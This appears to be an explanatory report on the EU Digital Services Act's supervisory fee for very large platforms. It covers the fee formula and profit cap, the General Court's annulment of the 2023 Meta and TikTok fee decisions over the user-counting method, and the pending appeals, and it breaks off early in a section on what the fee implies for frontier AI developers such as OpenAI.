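# The EU Digital Services Act supervisory fee, the Meta and TikTok court cases, and what they imply for levies on frontier AI developers

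## What is the supervisory fee, and what does it pay for?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), or Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on how online intermediaries handle illegal content and other risks. National authorities enforce its general rules, which apply to online platforms of all sizes. The largest platforms and search engines have further duties, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises. Since 2023, the companies that run these largest services have paid the Commission a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee raised €54.8 million in 2025.

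### Designation

A service enters this regime when the Commission designates it as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine". The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The provider, meaning the company to which the Commission addresses the decision, pays the fee. At the end of June 2026 there were 23 designated platforms and two search engines, according to the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026), the yearly cost forecast behind the fee. On 31 August the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, according to its German-language notice *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider, which for these three services is around the turn of the year.

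Providers' main duty is to assess systemic risks in the design and use of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health and minors. They must then reduce those risks. They must also undergo independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements, give researchers access to data, let users switch off recommendations based on profiling, and pay the supervisory fee (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can demand information, open investigations and fine a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

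The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023* (2023) justifies central supervision on the grounds that services of this size affect public debate, the spread of information and trade across the whole Union, and that a single supervisor can treat them consistently. Prighter's *Recital 101*, part of an online copy of the law, gives the lawmakers' reasons for making the providers pay. (Recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law.) The Commission needs staff, expertise and money for the work. Member states may charge companies on their territory for national supervision, as Prighter's *Recital 111* also notes, and the lawmakers gave the Commission a fee of its own. They also reasoned that the largest services, because of their size and reach, heavily affect the systems that national and EU authorities share, so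 those services pay for the shared systems too.

### One method, many bills

Article 43 of the DSA creates the fee and leaves the details to the Commission, which has to set them through two kinds of legal act. A delegated act is a general rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. The Commission consults national experts first, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can object. An implementing act applies rules that already exist.

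Article 43, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the Commission to set out the method for the fee in a delegated act. The act must cover how to estimate the costs, how to calculate each provider's fee and its upper limit, and how to arrange payment. Each year the Commission must then adopt an implementing act for each provider, applying that method to set the fee. Parliament and the Council can veto the delegated act but not these yearly decisions, for which the Commission need only consult a committee of national representatives whose opinion is not binding.

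It therefore matters which act contains a given rule. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel case brought by Meta, the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the 2023 fee decisions because the Commission had put the method for counting users in the implementing acts instead of a delegated act. Companies can also challenge each yearly decision separately. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven such cases pending at the end of March 2026, including two from Google that each concerned five services.

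The delegated act is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), dated 2 March 2023. The four-week consultation on it drew only 11 replies, four of them from individual citizens. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, saying that the lawmakers had already made the substantive choices. In May 2025, before the judgments, *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (Newman, 2025) reported that the Commission would propose a change to the rule by the end of June. The June 2026 cost forecast still relies on the 2023 act and mentions no amendment.

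### Costs that the fee may cover

Article 43(2) ties the fee to the Commission's supervisory tasks under the DSA and names these in particular:

- designating services
- running the public database in which platforms record their reasons for removing or restricting content
- running the information-sharing system that links the Commission with national authorities, known as AGORA
- handling disputes between national authorities that reach the Commission
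- supporting the European Board for Digital Services, where the national authorities meet
- supervising, investigating and taking enforcement action against the providers of designated services

An annex to the delegated act lists the kinds of spending these tasks involve, such as studies, consultants, software, databases, travel, meetings and agreements with other public bodies. The lists of tasks and spending are both open-ended.

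Before the Commission adopted the delegated act, industry objected to the range of costs the fee would cover. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, argued in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Act* (2023) that investigation and enforcement go beyond supervision, and that law-abiding providers should not pay for cases against others that break the law. But recital 101 of the DSA expressly includes the costs of investigation and enforcement. CCIA Europe also wanted fines to reduce later fees, which the final act does not provide for, and wanted the fee to exclude conference travel. The act allows the Commission to charge for events that build expertise on systemic issues, and the forecast for 2027 includes conferences. All supervisory travel in 2025 cost only €0.15 million.

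The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year and divides that sum among the providers. Higher profits or more designations do not in themselves raise the total, whereas a tax at a fixed rate would bring in more money whenever the companies earned more. Profit matters only for the cap, which limits each provider's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the preceding financial year.

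The fee is also earmarked for supervising very large platforms. EU budget law classes it as "external assigned revenue", income from outside the budget that the Commission may spend only on a stated purpose, and it has its own budget line.

### The yearly cycle

The delegated act sets a deadline for each step:

- **30 June:** the Commission publishes its estimate of the next year's costs, alongside the draft EU budget.
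- **31 August:** providers send in their latest financial statements. If a provider sends none, the Commission presumes that the cap does not apply to it.
- **30 September:** the Commission sends each provider a provisional bill, and the provider has two weeks to comment.
- **30 November:** the Commission adopts the implementing acts that fix the final amounts.
- **31 December:** providers pay. Late payers owe interest at the European Central Bank's refinancing rate plus 3.5 percentage points.
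- **31 March:** the Commission reports on the past year's costs and fees to Parliament and Council, and publishes the report.

CCIA Europe complained that this calendar ignores companies whose financial year ends at another time, and that payment is due in the month when finance departments are closing their books. The European Commission replied that the DSA sets the timing and that the calculation uses existing data. Payment has gone smoothly. The only late payment on record for the 2024 round was Meta's, which arrived on 8 January 2025 with interest. The Commission's first cost report, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), was also late. It was due on 31 March 2024 but is dated 6 November, a delay the Commission blamed on the novelty of the budget procedures.

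Providers pay in December for the following year, so no fee covered the start-up period from November 2022 to the end of 2023. The general EU budget paid the €26.14 million cost of the Article 43(2) tasks during that period.

### Totals and the surplus

The table shows the four rounds so far, in millions of euros. It follows the Commission in truncating figures to two decimals instead of rounding them.

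| Round | Year it pays for | Total fees | Actual cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | 45.24 | 45.75 | −0.51 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 58.21 | 42.56 | +15.65 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 54.81 | report due March 2027 | |
| 2026 | 2027 | 42.87 (forecast) | report due March 2028 | |

The 2026 figure is the June 2026 forecast, but the final total should match it, because in 2025 the providers paid exactly the €54,819,372 given in the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2025). Payment for the 2026 round is due on 31 December.

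The €15.65 million surplus arose because the Commission collected fees for more staff and equipment than it paid for in 2025. Staff cost €8.06 million less than planned because 80 recruits arrived late. Other spending was €7.59 million below plan, with savings on IT, travel and Board meetings. The Commission subtracts a surplus from the next total it has yet to charge, rather than refunding it in cash. It expects to spend €58.53 million in 2027, so it subtracts the €15.65 million and charges €42.88 million in 2026. Providers paid the surplus in December 2024, so they wait two years for the reduction, and the delegated act adds no interest.

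The deduction lowers the total for everyone who pays in 2026, so the money does not all go back to the companies that paid it. WhatsApp benefits even though the Commission designated it only in January 2026. Stripchat, a pornography site that lost its designation in 2025, gets none of the money.

So the fall from €54.8 million to €42.9 million does not mean that supervision has become cheaper. The €58.53 million forecast for 2027 is the highest of the four. It is based on 270 full-time posts, compared with about 138 in 2025, and the Commission had already planned for 270 in 2026. Its hiring has run late before. In 2024 it spent €6.82 million less on staff than forecast, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), but a €7.34 million overspend on other items more than offset this. If recruitment has lagged again in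 2026, another surplus is likely.

### What the money bought in 2025

The Commission spent €42.56 million on fee-funded tasks in 2025, including €21.15 million on staff. The staff amounted to about 138 full-time equivalents, counting only the hours worked on these tasks. Two thirds (92) were contract agents, who work on fixed terms and cost the Commission little more than half as much as permanent officials. Another 34 were officials and temporary agents, and 12 were experts on loan from national administrations.

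The other €21.41 million paid for outside help and equipment. The largest single item was €5 million to the EU Intellectual Property Office for expertise on intellectual property infringements on the designated services. Another €1 million went to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a unit of the Commission's research service that gives technical support to investigations. Nine contracts worth €3.54 million in total covered subjects such as financial scams, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. Most of the rest went on IT: cloud services, software, databases, forensic equipment and outside developers.

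The mix of staff and other costs had changed a good deal in a year. In 2024, staff cost €12.58 million and everything else cost €33.16 million, including €7 million for the algorithmic transparency centre. The Commission has been replacing contracts with its own staff, so the total depends more on how fast it can hire.

In 2025 the Commission sent providers more than 80 requests for information, issued seven preliminary findings of infringement and imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X. The general EU budget paid a further €3.57 million that year for DSA work outside Article 43(2), such as general policy guidance and support for action against smaller services.

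### The breakdown that industry asked for

In its 2023 comments, CCIA Europe asked the European Commission to report its costs separately for each provider. It argued that the figures would show how much risk each service poses and would let the Commission adjust the fees accordingly. It also wanted proof that the fee does not subsidise work under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's separate competition law for large platforms. The Commission answered that a forecast before each year and a report after it would give enough transparency.

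Those documents are fairly detailed about what the Commission buys. They show, for example, that 12 agency workers cost €0.138 million in 2025. But they do not divide the costs by provider or by investigation, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether X or TikTok takes up more of the budget than it contributes. Outsiders also cannot check how the Commission separates DSA work from Digital Markets Act work, and have only its statement that it counts just the time spent on Article 43(2) tasks. A breakdown by provider would help with scrutiny, but it could not by itself lead to the adjustment the association had in mind, because Article 43(5) requires fees in proportion to user numbers, whatever each provider costs to supervise.

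The European Commission's reports also omit what each provider pays, although the Commission's own rule appears to require it. The DSA calls only for the total, but Article 8(3) of the delegated act calls for the amount of fees "charged per provider of designated service or services". The Commission's first report repeated the words "per provider" but gave one figure for all providers, €45,243,000. Its 2025 and 2026 reports described the same duty without those words and again gave one figure.

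## How is each company's share worked out, and who ends up paying?

The Commission first divides its estimated costs among the designated services according to how many people in the EU use them. It then caps each provider's fee based on its profit and charges any amount above the cap to the other providers. The rules are in Articles 4 and 5 of the 2023 delegated act.

### From user numbers to a basic amount

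Each service starts with a "basic amount":

basic amount = total cost × (U × T) ÷ (sum of U × T over all designated services)

U is a coefficient for a service's size. An annex to the European Commission's delegated act bases it on the service's average monthly active recipients, the DSA's measure of users in the EU. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users has a U of 1. U rises by 0.2 for every further 10 million users, so it is 2 at 100 million users and 4 at 200 million.

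Because U moves in steps, the basic amount is only roughly proportional to users. A service with 45 million users pays the same as one with 54.9 million, but at 55 million the charge rises by about a fifth. For a service with 200 million users, the next step adds about 5%. The draft act had steps of five million users, according to CCIA Europe's comments on it. With the wider steps in the final act, a small counting error is less likely to change a bill, but it changes the bill by more when it does.

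T is the fraction of days in the year on which the designation is in force. The designation counts from four months after notification until four months after notice of its withdrawal. WhatsApp, which the Commission designated on 26 January 2026, therefore has a T of about 0.6 for 2026. Stripchat lost its designation in 2025 but still received a fee decision that year, which it is contesting in court. In the 2023 round, T made almost no difference because the first 19 services all came under the rules at about the same time.

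Only relative size matters in this formula, as the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) also notes. The bills would hardly change if the Commission overestimated every service's users by 10%, but if it overestimated only one service's users, that service would pay too much and the others too little.

### The cap

The Commission adds up the basic amounts for all of a provider's services and caps the total at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit, so a provider that made a loss pays nothing. If the provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the Commission uses the whole group's profit. It takes the profit figure from the company's financial statements, prepared under international or EU accounting rules or an accepted foreign standard.

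The fee is capped at 0.05% of a provider's annual worldwide net income. A provider below the cap pays according to its user numbers and the sums that capped providers leave unpaid. News reports often present the cap as the fee's rate. Reuters' *Meta and TikTok challenge tech fees in second highest EU court* (2025), for example, describes "a supervisory fee amounting to 0.05%" of that income, and a later article in Insurance Journal repeats the mistake.

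Those unpaid sums make up the residual amount. The Commission divides it among the providers still below their caps, again in proportion to U × T. If the extra charge pushes another provider over its cap, the Commission cuts that provider's bill to the cap and redistributes the excess, repeating this until none is left.

### A worked example

Suppose supervision costs €50 million and there are four services, A to D, each run by a different provider and designated for the whole year, so T is 1 for each. Their U values add up to 10, so each unit of U costs €5 million. Amounts in the table, except profits, are in millions of euros.

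| Service | Users (millions) | U | Basic amount | Group profit | Cap | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 20 | €60 billion | 30 | 28 |
| B | 150 | 3 | 15 | €40 billion | 20 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 10 | loss | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 1 | 5 | €4 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 500 | 10 | 50 | | 52 | 50 |

C made a loss, so its bill falls from €10 million to zero. D's bill falls from €5 million to its cap of €2 million. That leaves €13 million to redistribute.

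In the first round, A and B are still below their caps, so they split the €13 million in the ratio 4 to 3. A's share is €7.43 million, which brings its bill to €27.43 million. B's share is €5.57 million, which brings its bill to €20.57 million, €0.57 million over its cap.

In the second round, the Commission cuts B's bill to €20 million. Only A is still below its cap, so the Commission adds the €0.57 million cut from B's bill to A's, which rises to €28 million.

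Before the cap, every provider would have paid 10 cents per user. With the cap, A pays 14 cents, B about 13 cents, D 4 cents and C nothing. A's bill is below 0.05% of its profit. If each provider paid 0.05% of its profit, the four would pay €52 million in total, €2 million more than the cost of supervision.

If B's profit in the example fell to €35 billion, the four caps would add up to only €49.5 million, and no provider would be liable for the last €0.5 million. The delegated act requires the Commission to continue until no residual amount remains, but it has no rule for when every provider has reached its cap. This is very unlikely to happen as long as several very profitable groups run designated services.

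### Who paid in 2023

The Commission's reports do not list individual bills, so the figures come mostly from the press. Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (October 2023) reported the provisional figures for the first round, citing people familiar with them. Amazon and X would pay nothing. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, would together pay about €31 million of the €45.2 million total, or 69%. Snapchat's owner, Snap, and Pinterest had both made losses in 2022. Snap confirmed that it would pay nothing, and Pinterest did not comment.

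The following February, SiliconANGLE's *Meta and TikTok cry foul over EU's DSA enforcement fees* (2024) put Meta's bill at about €11 million and TikTok's at about €3.9 million. Meta's figure matches its cap. The group reported a net income of $23.2 billion for 2022, or about €22 billion at that year's average exchange rate, and 0.05% of that is €11 million. The match is approximate because the press figure is rounded, but it strongly suggests that profit rather than user numbers determined Meta's final bill. If so, a lower user count would have saved Meta money only if it had brought the bill below the cap.

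The reports do not show whether Meta's basic amount was already above the €11 million cap, so that other providers paid part of its share, or whether it started lower and reached the cap through redistribution, which would mean Meta paid part of another provider's share.

Alphabet seems to have been in the position of service A. Subtracting Meta's €11 million from the joint figure leaves about €20 million for Alphabet. Its cap was about €28 million, based on its 2022 net income of $60 billion, so it would have had to pay more whenever another provider reached its cap. TikTok's position is harder to check because its parent, ByteDance, is privately held and does not publish full accounts. A bill of €3.9 million would equal the cap only if the group's profit had been €7.8 billion.

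The cap protects Meta less as its profits grow. Meta's net income for 2024 was $62.4 billion, which put its cap for the 2025 round at about €29 million, more than half of all the fees charged that year. Its bill therefore probably depends more on user numbers and redistribution than it used to.

### Loss-making companies pay nothing

Some of the companies that pay consider the exemption for loss-making providers unfair, because those providers can still need a great deal of supervision. Bloomberg News gave X and Amazon as examples in 2023. X had spent months in public disputes with regulators, and Amazon had sued the Commission over its designation. Meta has repeatedly complained that the exemption leaves other companies to pay "a disproportionate amount of the total".

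The Commission replies that the cap reflects ability to pay. Under recital 7 of the delegated act, net income (revenue minus costs) takes this ability into account, "including in case of loss-making providers". An earlier draft of the act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2022), lacked that phrase. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission adds that lawmakers wanted a fee that could not significantly affect a provider's economic viability. A loss-making company should therefore pay nothing, even if the loss is unrelated to the designated service. The Commission also notes that net income is a suitable measure for not-for-profit providers.

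Net income can be a poor measure of a company's ability to pay. Amazon had revenue of $514 billion in 2022 and could easily have paid a few million euros, but it reported a net loss of $2.7 billion. That loss came after a $12.7 billion fall in the value of its stake in the electric vehicle maker Rivian, which was unrelated to the supervision of its online shop in Europe. Under a cap based on turnover, the measure the DSA uses for fines, Amazon would have had to pay.

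But the Commission cannot make that change by itself, because the DSA bases the cap on net income. When the General Court annulled the 2023 decisions, Meta said it looked forward to "the flaws in the methodology being addressed", citing the treatment of loss-making companies. A new delegated act could change how the Commission measures profit or redistributes unpaid sums, but only the EU's lawmakers could replace net income with turnover.

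The exemption also ends when a company stops making losses. Amazon returned to profit in 2023 and is now among the companies contesting their 2025 fee decisions.

### Profitable companies cover the shortfall

CCIA Europe argued in 2023 that redistribution breaks Article 43(5)(b), which requires fees to be proportionate to user numbers, because a provider can pay far more than its user numbers justify. It also called the arrangement "punitive" for companies that comply with the law. TikTok's lawyer Bill Batchelor made a similar complaint at the General Court's hearing in June 2025, saying the fee made TikTok pay "not just for itself, but for other platforms".

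The European Commission answers that the residual amount is equally proportionate because it also divides that amount by user numbers. According to Recital 8, the purpose of redistribution is to ensure that the fees always cover the full annual cost.

This answer holds among providers below their caps, where a second provider the same size as A would pay the same as A. It does not hold between capped and uncapped providers, since A pays 14 cents per user and D only 4. Some difference is unavoidable because the DSA itself sets a cap, and a capped provider pays less than its proportionate share.

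The DSA does not expressly settle who should pay the rest. Article 43(2) requires the fees to cover the Commission's estimated costs, which supports redistribution. But the article does not mention residual amounts, and the Commission added the redistribution mechanism in the delegated act. If the general EU budget covered the shortfall instead, uncapped providers would pay only their basic amounts, but taxpayers would pay part of the cost of supervising the largest platforms.

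### The cap depends on the whole group's profit

The DSA ties the cap to the income of the provider, the company that receives the designation decision. For TikTok, that is TikTok Technology Ltd in Dublin, and Meta's fee decision also concerns its Irish subsidiary. But Article 5(2) of the delegated act uses the profit of the whole group. CCIA Europe considered this inconsistent with the DSA and wanted the cap to depend only on profits from the supervised activities. At the hearing, TikTok's lawyer argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

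The choice of accounts can greatly change a company's bill. Suppose Meta's Irish subsidiary had earned a tenth of the group's 2022 profit. A cap based on the subsidiary's accounts would have been €1.1 million instead of €11 million, and other providers would have had to pay the remaining €9.9 million.

The Commission's main argument is that the group's money is available to the subsidiary. Its lawyer Lorna Armati told the court that a group with consolidated accounts can use its resources as a whole to bear the fee, Reuters reported. In the memorandum, the European Commission gives further reasons:

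- Group accounts prevent a company from lowering its fee through the way it arranges its subsidiaries, and ensure that similar businesses with different corporate structures receive the same treatment.
- EU competition law already uses consolidated figures for the upper limits on fines.
- Audited group profits are comparable across companies and countries. The national experts whom the Commission consulted in December 2022 also pointed out that it is difficult to isolate the profit of a single service.

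These are good practical reasons, particularly for multinational companies that can influence where their profits appear, but they do not fully resolve the conflict with the wording. The DSA refers to the provider's income, and the delegated act identifies the provider as a particular company. The group rule can also reduce a fee, because a profitable subsidiary pays nothing if its group makes a loss.

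Meta's February 2024 lawsuit challenged the use of group profit and the redistribution of residual amounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Meta Platforms filed lawsuit challenging European Commission's supervisory fees*. TikTok also challenged both rules, but the General Court annulled the fee decisions over the user-counting method and did not rule on either rule. Group profit is in dispute again in the cases against the 2025 fees, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

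The two complaints conflict. If the courts required the Commission to use subsidiaries' profits, some caps would fall and the residual amount would grow. A company whose subsidiary made little profit would pay less, while companies still below their caps would pay even more of other companies' shares.

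## Why did the General Court annul the fees of Meta and TikTok?

On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission should have set out its method for estimating user numbers in a delegated act. The Commission had used its own method for every service and described it only in an annex to the individual fee decisions. Meta and TikTok therefore won on a narrower point than group profit or redistribution, and they did not get their money back.

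### How the Commission counted users

Providers must publish their own user numbers every six months, and the Commission can use those numbers to decide which services to designate. For the 2023 fees, it instead used estimates of how many people use apps and websites from two companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one "common methodology" to all the designated services.

According to the TikTok ruling, the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), the Commission said it could not reliably compare the providers' figures in the time it had. It said the providers had used different methods and data, with varying precision. Some had published little about their methods, and some claimed confidentiality. Time was limited because the delegated act refers to the data available on 31 August and requires provisional bills a month later.

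The DSA's definition of a user leaves room for such differences, so two providers can follow the rules and still produce figures that are hard to compare. Anyone who sees a platform's content counts as an active recipient, even without an account or a purchase. Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* discusses a separate judgment on the designation of the online fashion shop Zalando, in which the General Court noted that the minimum length of a visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Providers should avoid counting the same person twice, but the DSA does not let them track people to do so.

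Overcounting did not concern the court in the Zalando case, because designation depends only on whether a service passes 45 million users. But an overcount raises the fee. According to Energy Daily, TikTok had reported 125 million monthly users in the EU, which gives a size coefficient of 2.6. An outside estimate 10 million higher would raise the coefficient to 2.8 and the fee by about 7%, or nearly €0.3 million on the €3.9 million reported in the press.

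### What the companies argued

TikTok raised the winning argument before the Commission set the final fee. The Commission sent it a provisional figure on 29 September 2023, and TikTok replied on 12 October. During that procedure, TikTok objected that the common method had no legal basis. The Commission answered that the delegated act allowed it to use "any other information available", and it adopted the final decisions for both companies on 27 November. Both paid, and both sued in early February 2024.

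TikTok made five pleas, as lawyers call the separate grounds of a case:

1. The Commission counted users unlawfully. It should have used the providers' own figures, its method departed from the DSA's definition of a user and discriminated between platforms, and it had no power to set such a method in an implementing act. The rule in the delegated act on sources of user data was itself illegal.
2. The cap should not depend on the profit of the whole group.
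3. The redistribution of residual amounts makes fees disproportionate to user numbers.
4. The delegated act's rule on staff costs goes beyond the costs that the DSA allows the Commission to recover.
5. The Commission infringed TikTok's right to be heard and did not give adequate reasons.

Meta's six pleas covered much of the same ground in a different order, according to the Polish edition of the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 5 lutego 2024 r* (2024). The first plea concerned group profit and the second redistribution. In the third and fourth, Meta complained that the Commission had not heard it on the residual amounts or the counting method, and had not explained the method. In the fifth, it challenged the method itself, citing the DSA's rules on delegated acts. In the sixth, it alleged that the Commission had miscalculated its fee. At the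 hearing in June 2025, Meta told the judges that it was not trying to avoid its fair share, TipRanks reported.

### A lawful method in the wrong act

The General Court first rejected TikTok's claim that the Commission had to use the providers' own figures. Nothing in the DSA or the delegated act rules out a common method. The fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, and the Commission had reason to doubt that the providers had all counted consistently. Measuring every service the same way served transparency and equal treatment.

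The court also accepted that the Commission could use outside data. Article 4(2) of the delegated act lists three sources: figures that providers report, figures that the authorities request from them, and any other information available to the Commission. The court read these as alternatives with no order of priority.

The Commission lost on where it had put the method. The court's argument has four steps:

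1. Article 43 of the DSA requires a delegated act with the "detailed methodology" for individual fees, which must be proportionate to user numbers.
2. The Commission cannot work out the fee without first working out those numbers, so the counting method is "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee.
3. The delegated act must therefore contain at least "sufficiently detailed elements" of the counting method.
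4. The 2023 act does not. Its formula takes the number of users as given, and its list of three sources repeats the list that the DSA already contains for designation.

The Commission could not use the annex to the fee decisions to fill the gap, because no provision lets it complete the fee method through an implementing act. By using the annex, it had bypassed consultation with national experts and the right of Parliament and the Council to object. The court's press release gives the same ground for both judgments, and Garot matches the central paragraph of the TikTok ruling to one in the Meta ruling.

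### Why the Commission's defences failed

The Commission argued that designation and fee-setting are separate procedures. Article 33(3) of the DSA mentions a delegated act on counting users for designation, but Article 43 contains no such reference for the fee. The court accepted that the wording differs but held that "average monthly active recipients" must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, and that the lawmakers would have said so clearly if they had wanted two regimes.

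The court also rejected the Commission's description of the annex as a mere statement of reasons that told providers what data the Commission had used and how. The annex had "methodology" in its title, and the court found that its wording, content and length made it a general document for all providers.

At the hearing, the Commission added that a very detailed delegated act would be "counter-productive", because it might need updating every year as estimation techniques improved. The judges replied that the Commission had not shown its existing annex to be too detailed for a delegated act. They also pointed to recital 77 of the DSA, which gives market and technical change as the reason for allowing delegated acts on this subject.

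The ruling does not seem to require a new delegated act every year. A delegated act could fix how to define, combine and adjust the estimates, and the Commission could then enter new data each year. The Commission was right that adopting a new act annually would be awkward, because the calendar is tight and the current act did not appear in the Official Journal until three months after its adoption.

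The Commission's last argument was that it needed to protect business secrets and the data companies' confidential information. It could not explain why an implementing act would protect them better than a delegated act. In any case, the annex did not contain the confidential information.

### Questions the court left open

Once it had found this fault, the General Court did not need to examine the other arguments. It left open the questions about group profit and redistribution, as well as whether the Commission had charged for too wide a range of costs and respected the companies' right to be heard.

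The court also did not check the user estimates. de la Vega (2025), in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, writes that the court found the use of third-party figures compatible with the DSA. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, say that the court left open whether relying on such data is fair or proportionate. Both accounts are right because they address different questions. The Commission may use outside data in principle, but the court did not rule on whether these estimates were accurate, fitted the legal definition or treated some platforms worse than others.

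The ruling may also affect more than fees. Garot reads it as requiring one method of counting users for every purpose in the DSA, including designation. The Commission's original proposal for the DSA would have required the Commission to adopt a delegated act on counting users, but under Article 33(3) of the final law it only "may" do so. Garot, following the legal scholar Martin Husovec, argues that the court has in effect restored the obligation.

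That goes further than the court needed to in order to annul two fee decisions, but it follows from the insistence on one meaning throughout the law. It also makes the problem harder to fix. If a new method must also be used for designation, it could move services across the 45 million threshold, changing which services are designated as well as how the Commission divides the fee.

### Why no refund followed

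An annulment normally cancels a decision from the outset, so the Commission would have had to repay the fees. But EU courts can keep the effects of an annulled act in place for a time. The Commission asked for this, arguing that it had already used the money and that annulment would affect what other providers owed. TikTok replied that an immediate annulment would do no serious harm.

The court sided with the Commission. It had found no error in the obligation to pay a fee for 2023, only in how the Commission had set the amount. An immediate refund would have taken money from the Commission while the companies still owed a fee in principle, and the Commission could not issue a valid new bill until it had a new or amended delegated act. According to press figures, Meta and TikTok had paid about €15 million, a third of the total fees for 2023.

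The 2023 decisions stay in force until the Commission replaces them. It must do so within a reasonable period of no more than 12 months after the judgment becomes final. It must also pay TikTok's legal costs. A recount could raise or lower the two companies' bills. If it lowered them, someone would have to make up the difference. The TikTok judgment does not settle whether the Commission could reopen the 2023 bills of providers that did not go to court.

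### The appeals

The Commission at first treated the fault as a formality. A spokesperson said it had 12 months to adopt a delegated act "to formalize the fee calculation" and to issue new decisions (Insurance Journal, 2025). Ten weeks later, on 20 November 2025, it appealed the Meta judgment (C-744/25 P), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The TikTok appeal is C-745/25 P. The time limit is two months and ten days from notification, so if the Commission received the Meta judgment on the day the court delivered it, it filed on the last possible day.

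The appeal is about the choice of legal instrument, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). The Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law, so it will not recheck the figures from Sensor Tower and Similarweb.

The appeals also stopped the 12-month period from starting. Under the court's order, the period starts on the day the judgment becomes final, and a judgment under appeal is not final. The year will therefore begin only if the Court of Justice dismisses the appeals. If the Commission had accepted the judgments, the deadline would have fallen around 20 November 2026. Garot and de la Vega both count the year from the date of the judgments instead, which would have ended it in September 2026.

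If the Commission won on appeal, the Court of Justice would still have to either decide the companies' remaining pleas, including those on group profit and redistribution, or send the cases back to the General Court.

*EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Commission had given lower priority to writing down a method for counting users. There was still no clear method in August, when *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that smaller and hybrid services could not be sure whether they had crossed the threshold for supervision by the Commission. Brandstätter expected the pending court cases to bring more clarity.

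### A new round of cases each year

The Commission has continued to issue fee decisions under the 2023 delegated act. It adopted TikTok's 2025 decision on 26 November 2025, eleven weeks after the judgment, and TikTok challenged it on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees*. Meta had filed its own challenge two days earlier. If the Commission again used a counting method that is not in the delegated act, the newer decisions have the same flaw as those of 2023. The General Court noted that a new method could affect the 2024 fees.

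The European Commission listed these cases as pending at the end of March 2026:

| Fee round | Designated services | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Facebook and Instagram | T-55/24, on appeal as C-744/25 P |
| 2023 | TikTok | T-58/24, on appeal as C-745/25 P |
| 2024 | TikTok | T-88/25 |
| 2024 | Facebook and Instagram | T-89/25 |
| 2024 | Google Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube | T-92/25 |
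| 2025 | Stripchat | T-70/26 |
| 2025 | Facebook and Instagram | T-73/26 |
| 2025 | Google Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube | T-89/26 |
| 2025 | TikTok | T-90/26 |
| 2025 | Amazon Store | T-91/26 |
| 2025 | Zalando | T-92/26 |

Challenges have risen from two for the 2023 round to three for 2024 and six for 2025. Each decision has its own deadline for going to court, so a company that wants to benefit from a later ruling has to sue every year. It still has to pay in the meantime, as all six challengers did for 2025.

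Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat, three of the companies contesting their 2025 fees, have also challenged their designations. All three lost in the General Court, Stripchat in October 2026, and Peers lists appeals by Amazon and Zalando as pending. If the Court of Justice annulled a designation, the fees for that service would lose their legal basis, regardless of how the Commission had counted its users.

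## What does the European fee imply for a levy on frontier AI developers?

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's stricter rules, as Schumacher reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). Its developer, OpenAI, is now subject to the supervisory fee but will probably pay nothing for several years, because it makes large losses. Google and Meta, which also train frontier AI models, were already subject to the fee because of services such as YouTube and Facebook.

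### What OpenAI will owe

The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it searches the web to answer some prompts. OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Google Search has 364 million and Microsoft's Bing 119 million. In the fee formula, ChatGPT's size coefficient (U) is therefore 3.2, compared with 7.2 for Google Search and 2.4 for Bing.

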